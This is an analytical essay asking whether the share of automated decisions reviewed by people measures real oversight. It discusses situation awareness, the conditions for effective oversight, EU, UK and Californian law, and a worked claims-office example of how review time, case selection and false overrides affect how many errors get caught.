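# Whether the Share of Automated Decisions Reviewed by People Measures Real Oversight

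## Automated decisions, human review and the review ratio

An automated decision system is software that applies fixed rules or a statistical model to the facts of a case and produces an outcome, such as the payment of an insurance claim, the refusal of a benefit, the price of a loan or a place on a shortlist. Insurers, public agencies, lenders and employers use such systems because they handle large numbers of similar cases faster and more cheaply than staff can. The software also makes mistakes, and customers, courts and regulators want to know whether anyone is in charge of it. Organisations often respond by reporting the share of decisions that a person reviews. It is harder to say how much anyone can infer from that share, which depends first on what is counted.

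An automated system makes decisions if its output, such as a payment or a refusal letter, takes effect unless somebody steps in, and it makes recommendations if nothing happens until a person acts on the output. The line is blurry in practice. When a caseworker accepts every recommendation within seconds, it is hard for a claimant to tell the system from one that decides. A system that holds each payment for two days so that staff can stop it falls somewhere between the two.

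Both kinds are on the market. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) includes survey responses from 143 companies that sell AI to the financial sector. For 21% of them, the most autonomous product recommends and a person decides. For 29% it acts with a person's approval, for 26% it acts while a person can intervene, and for 24% it acts alone. The companies volunteered for the survey and classified their own products, so the figures are rough. They also describe the most autonomy the products allow, and a bank that buys a fully autonomous product may still have a clerk check its decisions.

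### What goes into the ratio

The review ratio is the number of a system's decisions in a period that a person examined, divided by all the decisions the system made in that period:

review ratio = decisions that a person examined ÷ all decisions

If people examine 400 of the 8,000 automated decisions an office makes in March, its review ratio for that month is 5%. Some people call this the human-in-the-loop ratio. Recommendations count as decisions here, since otherwise a system that only makes recommendations would have no ratio. Reviewers are the people who examine individual cases. A supervisor is responsible for how the whole system behaves and may also review cases.

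The same review work can produce different review ratios, all of them accurate, depending on what counts as a decision. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications in a month. For each one, its software checks identity, scores the risk of fraud, works out what the applicant can afford and sets a price. Employees look only at the affordability result, and only for 200 applications. If a decision is the outcome of an application, the review ratio is 20%. If each of the four steps is a decision, the ratio is 200 out of 4,000, or 5%. If the lender counts only the 600 loans it granted, and employees looked at 180 of those, the ratio is 30%.

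The meaning of "examined" matters at least as much. Case-management software can log that an employee opened a file, or that the employee recorded a conclusion and a reason. If the lender's staff opened 200 files and wrote a reason in 120 of them, its ratio is either 20% or 12%, depending on which action counts. Files that employees reopen after customers object are also hard to classify, because a person has looked at them, but only because the customer objected. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, point out that people who call for a "human in the loop" often don't specify which human they mean. A review adds equally to the ratio whether the reviewer understands the business process, knows where the tool fails, or can report a problem but has no authority to overrule the software.

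The choice of period can change the ratio more than either of these. Suppose the reviewers of a new system examine all 1,000 decisions in January, then relax and examine only 50 of 1,000 in each of February and March. The ratio is 37% for the quarter but 5% for March, which better reflects current practice. Backlogs can also distort the ratio. If staff review February's files in March and the office counts reviews by the date they took place, the ratio for March can exceed 100%.

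### Four arrangements under one label

Many organisations say that they keep a human in the loop but don't report what share of automated decisions people review. A blog post by Prove AI, a company that sells tools for auditing AI, uses a bank's queue of money-laundering alerts to illustrate four different arrangements that are all called "human in the loop". The post gives no figures for how common each arrangement is, but the distinctions are sound without them.

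The strictest form of human review requires a person to approve every case before the decision takes effect. The software gathers the context and proposes an outcome, and the alert stays open until an analyst accepts the proposal, so the review ratio is always 100%. The number of analysts limits how many alerts the bank can close. When the queue grows, either alerts wait longer or analysts spend less time on each one.

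In many high-volume offices, software closes every alert that scores below a risk threshold and sends the rest to an analyst. An adjustable threshold therefore determines the review ratio. If a bank raises the threshold, fewer alerts reach a person and the ratio falls, but, as Prove AI observes, the written description of the control can stay the same.

A bank can also let the software close every case and have quality-control staff check a random sample afterwards, so that the review ratio is the sampling rate. Random selection gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate however the errors are distributed, so Prove AI's objection that sampling assumes errors arrive at random is too strong. A small sample can still easily miss a cluster of errors in a rare type of case. The more serious limitation is that nobody reviews the decisions about customers outside the sample.

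Finally, a person may sign off a day's or a month's batch of decisions, or a summary of the batch, after the payments have gone out. The ratio is then 100% if one signature on 2,000 decisions counts as 2,000 reviews, and close to zero if it doesn't. Under the definition above, it counts as 2,000 reviews only if the person examined the cases.

Prove AI proposes publishing the proportion of items that a person actually reviewed. It calls this the coverage ratio, which is the same as the review ratio, and argues that publishing it would make the four arrangements trivially easy to tell apart. The ratio would distinguish a queue in which people review every item from one in which they review 4%, but it would not distinguish a 4% random sample from a queue in which the software flags 4% of cases for review. Those are very different controls, because in the flagged queue the software selects what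 people see, and they never see a mistake that it makes with confidence.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop when the system needs their approval to act, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance makes this distinction, and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes people on the loop as supervisors who intervene only when necessary. If the person does nothing, a system with a person in the loop holds its cases, while a system with a person on the loop goes ahead with all of them.

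Not everyone uses the terms this way. The Cambridge survey puts "AI recommends, human decides" outside the loop categories, whereas Chiodo and colleagues treat a person who picks from a machine's suggestions as one kind of human in the loop. They say the term has no well-defined formal meaning, and they sort set-ups by how much the person's answer can change the outcome. For example, a car's route planner may offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver step by step, from the departure time to the number of stops. The driver looks at every route in all three cases, so the review ratio is always 100%, even though a driver offered only one route can do no more than refuse it.

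The review ratio measures on-the-loop supervision even less well. A supervisor who watches daily totals and refusal rates on a dashboard, and who can halt the system, may go a year without opening a case, which gives a review ratio of zero. Yet that supervisor may know more about what the system is doing than a team of reviewers does.

### Where such numbers appear

Insurers report the straight-through processing rate, which is close to the reverse of a review ratio. Stealth Agents, a vendor that promotes the metric, defines it as the share of claims that go from intake to payment without human intervention. Under this definition, a claim that software refuses without human review doesn't count as straight-through, because it never reaches payment.

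Figures from the American insurer Travelers show how much the denominator matters. Its chief executive, Alan Schnitzer, told analysts that more than half of all claims were eligible for straight-through processing and that customers used it about two-thirds of the time, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026). If the two-thirds refers to eligible claims, as seems natural, then roughly a third of all claims go straight through, or about half a million of the 1.5 million that Travelers handled in 2025. A further 15% of claims go through what Schnitzer called advanced digital tools, but the figure does not show whether a person looks at those claims.

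The lending platform Upstart (2026) states that more than 90% of loans go through with no human intervention by Upstart. This figure excludes refused applications and doesn't account for anything that staff at Upstart's partner lenders may do. The share also varies widely by loan type. According to Upstart's *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), a little over one quarter of home loans were fully automated. Home loans are evidently too few to lower the overall share much.

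The largest official source is the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which collects the "statements of reasons" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to file for their content moderation decisions. In early September 2026 it showed 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, from 367 active platforms, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. The data do not show that a person reviewed the other 57%. Under the Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical specification for filing, platforms must mark each decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated, and must state separately whether automated means detected the content. The specification does not define "partially automated", so the 57% may include decisions in which a person played a very small part. The database also omits posts that software checked and left alone, because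 platforms file a statement only when they remove or otherwise restrict content, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

The platforms fill in these fields themselves, with uneven results. An academic audit, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. It found that the platforms only partly followed the database's structure, and that the structure did not entirely suit what they had to report. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, describe earlier researchers' finding that X reported only manual moderation in its statements but acknowledged automated tools in its transparency reports. Anyone who took the statements at face value would have calculated a review ratio of 100% for the content X restricted. Papaevangelou and Votta also studied 439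 million statements from eight very large platforms between September 2023 and January 2024 and found that automation accounted for the vast majority of decisions. The 43% figure for 2026 covers many more platforms and a different period, so it is not evidence that moderators now review more.

In hiring, 4Spot Consulting's *How to Measure Human Oversight in AI-Powered Recruiting* (2026) recommends tracking a "review completion rate", the percentage of AI outputs that received a documented human review before anyone acted on them. It treats a rate below 80% as a sign that the AI is making the final decisions. The firm sells recruiting automation and gives no evidence for the 80% threshold, so the page shows only that someone is promoting the metric. It sensibly warns against logging a review every time a recruiter opens a candidate's profile.

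No standard review ratio exists. Straight-through rates, the Commission's automation fields and review completion rates count different things and divide by different totals, and converting one into another requires information that the publishers leave out. Prove AI concedes that its coverage ratio is not a standard metric and that it knows of no one who reports it. Financial regulators seem unlikely to supply a definition soon. In the Cambridge survey, only 24% of the authorities that answered collected data on the industry's adoption of AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years.

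### Validity, and an office to test it on

A common definition would make the figures comparable, but it wouldn't settle whether they measure oversight. A measure is valid if it varies with what it is used to measure. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms whoever stands on it is consistent but not a valid measure of weight. The review ratio would be a valid measure of oversight only if it rose when the people responsible for a system knew more about what the system was doing and could correct it, and fell when they lost track.

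In an invented example, a claims office's system decides 10,000 claims a month, and 300 of those decisions are wrong, meaning that an experienced claims handler with the whole file and plenty of time would have decided otherwise. Some of the 300 pay out money the office does not owe, and others refuse valid claims. Nobody in the office knows which decisions are wrong, or how many. The reviewers have 500 hours a month between them, or three minutes a claim if they look at every one. The manager can spend those hours under any of the four arrangements, and can therefore report a review ratio of 100% or of a few per cent with the same staff and software.

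## What genuine oversight requires

A person oversees an automated system by keeping track of what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence how it runs or what effects it has. They call oversight effective if it reduces the risks the system creates. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that effective oversight has to make a tangible difference to outcomes, for example by preventing harm.

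That test is hard to apply to a single month. If the claims office's software made no mistakes in March, neither attentive nor inattentive reviewers would have corrected any decisions. They differ in what they would do with a wrong decision, which depends first on whether they would recognise it.

### Situation awareness

The best-known account of what it takes to keep track of a machine comes from aviation. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Mica Endsley, an engineer who worked on cockpit design, divides situation awareness into three levels. The first is noticing the relevant facts, the second is understanding what they mean together, and the third is anticipating what will happen next. Each level depends on the one below it, since a person can't interpret a warning light they haven't seen.

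A claims reviewer needs all three levels. Suppose the office's software approves a claim for a burst pipe. The reviewer notices that the customer's policy began on 1 March and that the plumber's invoice is dated 26 February (level 1). The reviewer realises that the pipe burst before the cover started, so the office owes nothing, and that the software probably checked the date the customer filed the claim (level 2). The reviewer also foresees that the payment will go out that night unless someone stops it, and that the software will make the same mistake whenever a new customer claims for old damage (level 3).

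A review can fail at each level. A reviewer with three minutes may never open the invoice. A new recruit may read both dates without seeing why they matter. An experienced handler may stop the payment, record the reason and open the next file without considering the other claims.

That experienced handler has case awareness, which means knowing whether this particular decision is right, and why. The handler lacks system awareness, which means knowing what the software is doing across cases, including its current rules, limits and any recent changes.

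A person can have either kind of awareness without the other. Suppose the software's supplier changes a rule on 1 April, and the system starts refusing storm damage claims from any address more than 20 kilometres from a weather station. During April it wrongly refuses 120 claims for this reason. The office has 20 reviewers who together examine all 10,000 claims, so each sees about six of these refusals among 500 files. A reviewer could correct all six and still think they were unrelated mistakes. An analyst who has never handled a claim notices that storm refusals have doubled since the start of April, and traces the rise to the new rule. The analyst has system awareness, but couldn't say whether a particular customer's roof was sound before the storm.

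The office's review ratio for April is 100%, and it would be the same without the analyst. Reviewers can gain case awareness by examining cases, but system awareness comes from comparing cases, which someone must be assigned to do.

Some researchers doubt that the concept of situation awareness explains anything. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who both study safety in complex systems, argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that such explanations are circular. An investigator might say that a crew flew into a hill because they had lost situation awareness, when the only evidence of the loss is that they flew into the hill. The explanation only renames the accident, and no evidence could show it to be false. Dekker and Hollnagel made the same complaint about "complacency". An office could easily fall into this habit too, if a manager blames a wrongly refused claim on a reviewer's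 "lack of awareness" without learning why the reviewer missed the error.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that a situation has a true state, which researchers can compare with what the operator believes, for instance by pausing a simulated flight and asking questions. Awareness measured this way is distinct from performance. A pilot can have a poor grasp of the situation during a flight that goes well, if nothing happens that requires a better one. They also argued that the concepts point to different remedies, because an operator with too much to do needs less work, whereas one who misunderstands the automation may need a better display.

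The reply answers Dekker and Hollnagel's objection only where someone has taken the measurement, and few offices have measured anything of the kind. An office should therefore ask questions with checkable answers, such as which rules changed last month or what share of storm claims the system now refuses, rather than "are our reviewers aware?" If the people in charge get these wrong, the office learns something about its oversight before any error comes to light.

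### Four conditions

A reviewer can know what is wrong with a decision and still be unable to do anything about it. Sterz and colleagues therefore treat knowledge as one of four conditions a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. The EDPS describes these conditions as having the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, agency, and intentions that fit the role.

The means to intervene were missing in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in England. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Even well-informed members therefore had no means to intervene. Sterz and colleagues also warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work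 or an objection that the organisation ignores by default.

Reviewers need to be able to interpret the information they receive. Since 2010 the Basque Country has used a tool called EPV-R to estimate the risk that a person will commit severe violence against a partner. Judges receive its score to help them decide. According to the EDPS, judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret the score, and people sometimes followed it uncritically. In Endsley's terms, they had reached the first level, perceiving the score, but not the second, understanding it. Adding an explanation to the score may not solve this problem. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments, some of them with machine recommendations. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

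The two publications describe the third condition differently. Sterz and colleagues call it self-control, meaning that the person can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can destroy self-control, and so can a job too dull for any normal person to concentrate on. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had a brake pedal and a view of the road but was watching a television show on a phone. The EDPS calls the condition agency and gives more weight to whether staff can overrule the system without fearing the consequences. In Poland, for example, some managers of public job centres forbade their advisers to overrule the system.

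People can also lack agency without being threatened. Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, retells how the researcher Antonio Aloisi ended up on the waiting list for a flight that an algorithm had overbooked. The airline had staff at the airport to sort out the problem, but they had almost nothing to decide. Following procedure, the staff gave the two free seats to the first two people on the list without considering anyone's circumstances.

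Fitting intentions are the hardest of the four to check from outside. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 hiring and lending professionals, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system, either a version designed to reduce bias or one that was not. According to the EDPS's summary, the participants did not tend to prefer the fair recommendations to the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness even when those interests were only implicit. Targets can have the same effect, as they did for Australian officials who processed welfare debts under the Robodebt scheme. A claims reviewer whose bonus depends on closing files also has a reason not to look for problems.

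The conditions are vague about how much is enough. Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" knowledge and deliberately leave the amount open, because the requirements differ between a factory robot and a university admissions tool. After any missed error, a critic can therefore declare that the reviewer's knowledge must have been insufficient, which is the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel criticized. The conditions are more useful before an error, as questions for a manager to answer about a particular reviewer and a particular kind of mistake.

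None of the four conditions includes the number of cases a person reviews. Reviewing fewer may even improve oversight. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a tool could pick out the job applicants whose automated evaluation was obviously fair and leave the rest to a person, who would then understand each case better. The review ratio would fall while oversight improved, provided that the tool did not overlook the same problems as the system it was checking.

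### What the law asks for

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the refusal of a benefit or of an online credit application. An organisation may take such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to show that a person was involved. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) cites the 2017 guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities, under which this involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review".

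Dutch courts have applied the rule to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that employees of a risk team in Kraków had looked into the cases, which would mean that people reviewed 100% of those deactivations. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that people had made the decisions, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It held that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had.

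A much larger case followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. The fine came after a complaint that the French regulator, the CNIL, received in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) explains that Uber's software temporarily blocked accounts when it detected suspected fraud, and that Uber permanently deactivated some drivers whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers it was making such decisions about them. Uber is appealing, and says that people now take part in these decisions. If the reasoning from 2023 holds, their involvement will help Uber only to the extent that it can show what they know and do.

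The organisation that reports the ratio may be different from the one that made the decision. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank could therefore review every application and report a ratio of 100%, even though the credit agency had made the decision that mattered and nobody there had reviewed the score.

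Article 22 also protects each person separately, so a high ratio doesn't satisfy it. If the claims office carefully reviews 9,500 of its 10,000 decisions, the other 500 customers have still received solely automated decisions. Any of them whose refusal has a serious enough effect can invoke Article 22, regardless of how many other decisions the office reviewed.

The United Kingdom has relaxed its version of the rule. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced the old Article 22. As Rijo explains, they generally permit significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, but keep tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The safeguards in Article 22C require the organisation to inform people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

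Human review has two functions in UK law, as the law firm Shoosmiths notes in *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local councils. It helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and it is one of the things an organisation may have to provide. The review ratio is relevant to each function in a different way.

For the first function, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets a demanding standard. The reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, take the relevant data into account, have the authority to change the outcome, and have enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations. This should happen every time, and spot checks don't suffice, because in the ICO's view the decisions nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement.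 All of an office's significant decisions would therefore fall outside the rules only if people reviewed 100% of them and every review met the standard. The criteria may yet change, since the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in November 2026.

For the second function, an office could comply even if people reviewed almost none of its decisions. It would treat its decisions as automated, tell people so, and provide a competent person to anyone who asked for one.

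Problems arise when an organisation wrongly believes it has chosen the first route. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a study of recruitment, found that most employers thought their software merely supported human decisions, although the evidence suggested that it was making them. In one case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated decisions. Measured by the manager's clicks, the review ratio would be 100%. An employer who believes that people are deciding has no reason to offer the safeguards for automated decisions, so the rejected candidates get neither a proper review nor the chance to contest a machine's decision.

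The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called in September for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's finding that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Sterz and colleagues discuss withholding the output until the reviewer has reached a conclusion. This would take roughly as long as deciding the case by hand, so the office would lose much of the saving it bought the software for. Privacy International, in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, reports that the government's two-month deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

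Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Much of this is system awareness. The high-risk list includes hiring, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not the handling of insurance claims in general. Article 14 was to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone this to 2 December 2027.

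Reviewing a large share of decisions is not enough to satisfy Article 14, and may not be necessary. An on-the-loop supervisor who understands a credit-scoring system's limits might comply without examining many individual loans. The article sets a review quota only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

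California has gone furthest in stating what a reviewer must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it will apply from 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog's account of the law, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with supporting information, such as personnel records, the worker's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, the employer may not use it.

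An employer covered by this rule needs a review ratio of 100% for the dismissals concerned, but a reviewer who only rereads the system's figures has not done what the law requires. This improves on a right to override. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals at a Baltimore warehouse "without input from supervisors", while the company maintained that supervisors could override it. Under SB 947 the possibility of an override would not be a defence. The law still has gaps. It doesn't cover hiring, the penalty is at most $500 per violation, workers can't sue, and an employer may argue that it relied on the system only a little.

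### Review for other reasons

These laws treat finding mistakes as only one purpose of human review, so there might still be a case for having reviewers even if they caught no errors. Crick draws on work by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who distinguish several roles that people play alongside machines. These include correcting errors, justifying decisions, answering for them, slowing the process down, and giving the people affected somebody to deal with.

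The last of these is valuable to a person whose claim the office has refused. The claimant may know something the form had no box for, and a person can listen to it. Even if the refusal stands, the claimant hears the reasons from someone who has to defend them. This is why both the GDPR and the UK rules give people a right to state their point of view and contest the outcome. The right is of little use to someone who doesn't know that a machine was involved, so Crick treats notice, reasons, challenge and redress as parts of the system that an organisation has to design.

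The review ratio is a poor measure of how many people get a hearing. If reviewers examine all 10,000 of an office's decisions without speaking to any customers, the ratio is 100%. If they instead speak with the 50 customers who ask for a conversation, and review nothing else, the ratio is 0.5%.

It seems right that somebody should be accountable for a decision that takes away a family's benefits, but a reviewer's name on the file may not be enough to establish who that is. According to Sterz and colleagues, people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they could affect it, knew enough about their situation and were in control of what they did. These are also the first three conditions of effective oversight, so a reviewer who doesn't meet them can't provide accountability either.

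In an experiment on the oversight of a drone that crashed, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The finding concerns how participants felt, which may not match how a court or an employer would treat them.

Courts and employers may well be harsher. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen when a highly automated system fails. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as SmarterArticles quotes Elish, because the human takes the blame. The Tempe crash fits the description fairly well. Federal investigators criticised Uber for relying on a system that did too little to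 detect and limit driver distraction, but Arizona prosecutors charged only the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was hardly blameless, but Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself. A claims reviewer who signs 160 files a day could be blamed in a similar way, though the stakes are lower.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies from around the world and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms, although most research suggests that they can't do so reliably. The policies also treat an algorithm as acceptable as long as a person is present, which legitimizes systems that agencies should have fixed or never adopted. Vendors and agencies can then shift the blame for any harm these systems cause to frontline staff.

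The ICO's findings on recruitment support the second half of this argument, since employers cited their hiring managers' involvement as the reason the stricter rules did not apply. The Amsterdam appeal ruling counts against it, because it shows that a court can examine whether human involvement is more than a formality, at least when drivers have the means to bring a case. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence on the first half as mixed, because some operators have identified a system's errors and researchers have learned something about what helps them do so. Even if Green is right about most existing arrangements, it doesn't follow that no arrangement could work.

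Green still wants algorithms to be supervised. Under Green's proposal, a government agency would have to justify adopting an algorithm in writing beforehand, with evidence that the planned form of human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the justification. A claims office held to that standard could not rely on its review ratio. It would have to find out how many of the 300 wrong decisions its reviewers catch in a month.

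## How the review ratio relates to the errors that people catch

Reviewers correct a wrong decision only if it reaches one of them, that person recognises it as wrong, and somebody then changes it. The number of errors an office corrects in a month is therefore a product of four numbers:

errors corrected = errors × share of errors that reach a reviewer × detection rate × share of detected errors that someone changes

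The detection rate is the share of wrong decisions put before reviewers that they recognise as wrong. The review ratio isn't one of the four factors, but it equals the second if the office picks cases at random, since a random 20% of cases contains, on average, 20% of the errors. If the office picks cases another way, the 20% it reviews could contain nearly all the errors or almost none.

American law requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of the disability claims that state agencies approve, before the approvals take effect. State employees make these decisions, not software, but the arithmetic of the review ratio is the same. The rule covers only approvals, so the review can catch benefits wrongly granted but not those wrongly refused.

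An error can also go unchecked in a case that somebody reviewed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a state that double-checks cases in SNAP, the main American food assistance programme, before it pays. Experienced caseworkers there spent under five minutes on each case and looked only for mistakes about income. Their review would not have covered a mistake about rent, although the case would still count towards the review ratio.

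The last factor, whether people fix the errors they find, is easy to forget because it seems obvious that they will. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 31% of them, something flagged that the work had gone off course, but no response removed the error. An AI model annotated the runs, and the sample excludes any run that a timely correction rescued, so the study can't show how often detected errors go uncorrected overall. The equivalent in a claims office is a reviewer who notes an error on the file but doesn't stop the payment.

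### Three ways to spend 500 hours

The claims office makes 300 wrong decisions among 10,000 and has 500 hours of reviewer time. This example assumes that a reviewer recognises 30% of errors when given three minutes per claim and 80% when given fifteen, and that the office changes every decision a reviewer recognises as wrong. Real recognition rates may well be lower, since people are often poor at noticing rare errors.

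If the reviewers look at all 10,000 claims, they have three minutes for each and catch 300 × 100% × 30% = 90 errors. If they look at a random 20%, they have fifteen minutes for each and catch 300 × 20% × 80% = 48. In this example, the higher review ratio catches nearly twice as many errors. Even perfect review of a random 20% would catch only about 60, because only about that many errors would reach a reviewer.

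When an office picks cases at random and has fixed hours for review, the number of errors it catches depends on the detection rate per minute. A three-minute review catches 30% of errors, or ten percentage points per minute, while a fifteen-minute review catches 80%, or about five points per minute. Giving more cases a shorter review catches more errors in total whenever the first minutes of a review are the most productive. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found roughly this pattern in an AI reviewer that checked drafts containing a planted defect. The reviewer caught 32% of the defects with one lookup per draft, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Nine lookups on one faulty draft would therefore find one defect, while one lookup on each of nine faulty drafts would find about three.

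People may differ from that reviewer, because a person needs time just to open a claim and work out what it is about. If three minutes were barely enough for that, and the detection rate fell below 16%, full review would catch fewer than 48 errors and the careful random sample would catch more.

*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) provides good evidence that time per case matters. The study covers 1.4 million American patent applications. The patent office gives examiners less time per application as they rise through the pay grades. An examiner of artificial intelligence applications gets 45 hours at the lowest grade studied and 23 at the highest. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through their promotions and found that, with less time, they searched less for earlier inventions and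 granted more patents. Halving the time raised the grant rate by 9 to 19 percentage points.

An examiner who can't give a reason for refusing must grant the patent, much as a reviewer who finds nothing wrong lets the software's decision stand. The comparison is imperfect, partly because patent examiners spend hours on a case rather than minutes. Frakes and Wasserman also could not observe which patents were invalid. They inferred that the extra patents were of lower quality because owners renewed them less often and other patents cited them less. Still, their study makes it hard to believe that an office can cut the time per case without catching a smaller share of errors.

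The office catches more errors if it can guess where they are. Suppose a risk score picks out 2,000 claims that contain 60% of the errors. Reviewers who spend fifteen minutes on each claim catch 300 × 60% × 80% = 144 errors, three times as many as with the random sample, at the same review ratio of 20%. Even with a less accurate score, targeted review catches more errors than full review as long as the chosen fifth of the claims contains more than 37.5% of the errors.

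Chohlas-Wood's simulation, which compares two ways to direct SNAP reviewers, suggests how much selection could matter in practice. In the first, a risk model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, but the reviewer still has to find it. The simulation assumes this search takes ten minutes for each part of the case and succeeds half the time. In the second, an AI system reads the documents and flags a specific discrepancy, which takes five minutes to check and leads to a correction 80% of the time if the error is real. Of the 27 jurisdictions that start with a payment error rate at or above 6%, risk scores alone bring 25 below that target, AI flags alone bring 19, and the two combined bring 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both reach the target, using risk scores alone typically takes about seven times as much reviewer time.

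Those figures depend heavily on the assumptions, and nobody has yet shown that AI can flag SNAP errors this reliably. But AI flags can't catch enough errors for Massachusetts to reach its goal, because no document reveals income from a job that the applicant never mentioned.

The riskiest case is not always the best one to review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compared two queues that each sent 20% of answers to review. One ranked answers by how likely they were to be wrong, and the other also considered whether they could be corrected with the available evidence. The two put nearly the same share of wrong answers under review, but the second left less exposure to wrong answers afterwards (0.72 against 0.88 on the paper's measure). However, the second queue completely missed one type of error, in which an answer distorts the scope of a claim.

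### Correct decisions that reviewers spoil

The example so far leaves out false overrides, but reviewers sometimes make them, changing a correct decision to a wrong one. Suppose they do this to 1% of the correct decisions they review. Correct decisions far outnumber wrong ones, so even this low rate produces many errors. A full review would cover 9,700 correct decisions and add 97 errors while correcting 90. After 500 hours of review, the office would have 307 wrong decisions instead of 300.

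| Claims reviewed | Minutes each | Errors reaching a reviewer | Errors corrected | False overrides | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 3 | 300 | 90 | 97 | −7 |
| Random 2,000 | 15 | 60 | 48 | 19 | 29 |
| Targeted 2,000 | 15 | 180 | 144 | 18 | 126 |

The random sample now does better than full review, whereas before it did worse. Full review does a small net harm if reviewers spoil 1% of correct decisions, as assumed here, but would do a small net good if that rate fell below about 0.93%. Targeted review is much less sensitive to the rate, and would still do some good if reviewers spoiled 7% of the correct decisions they saw. The table also treats all errors as equally bad. If most of the 90 corrected errors were refusals of large valid claims, and most of the 97 new ones were small overpayments, full review could still be worthwhile.

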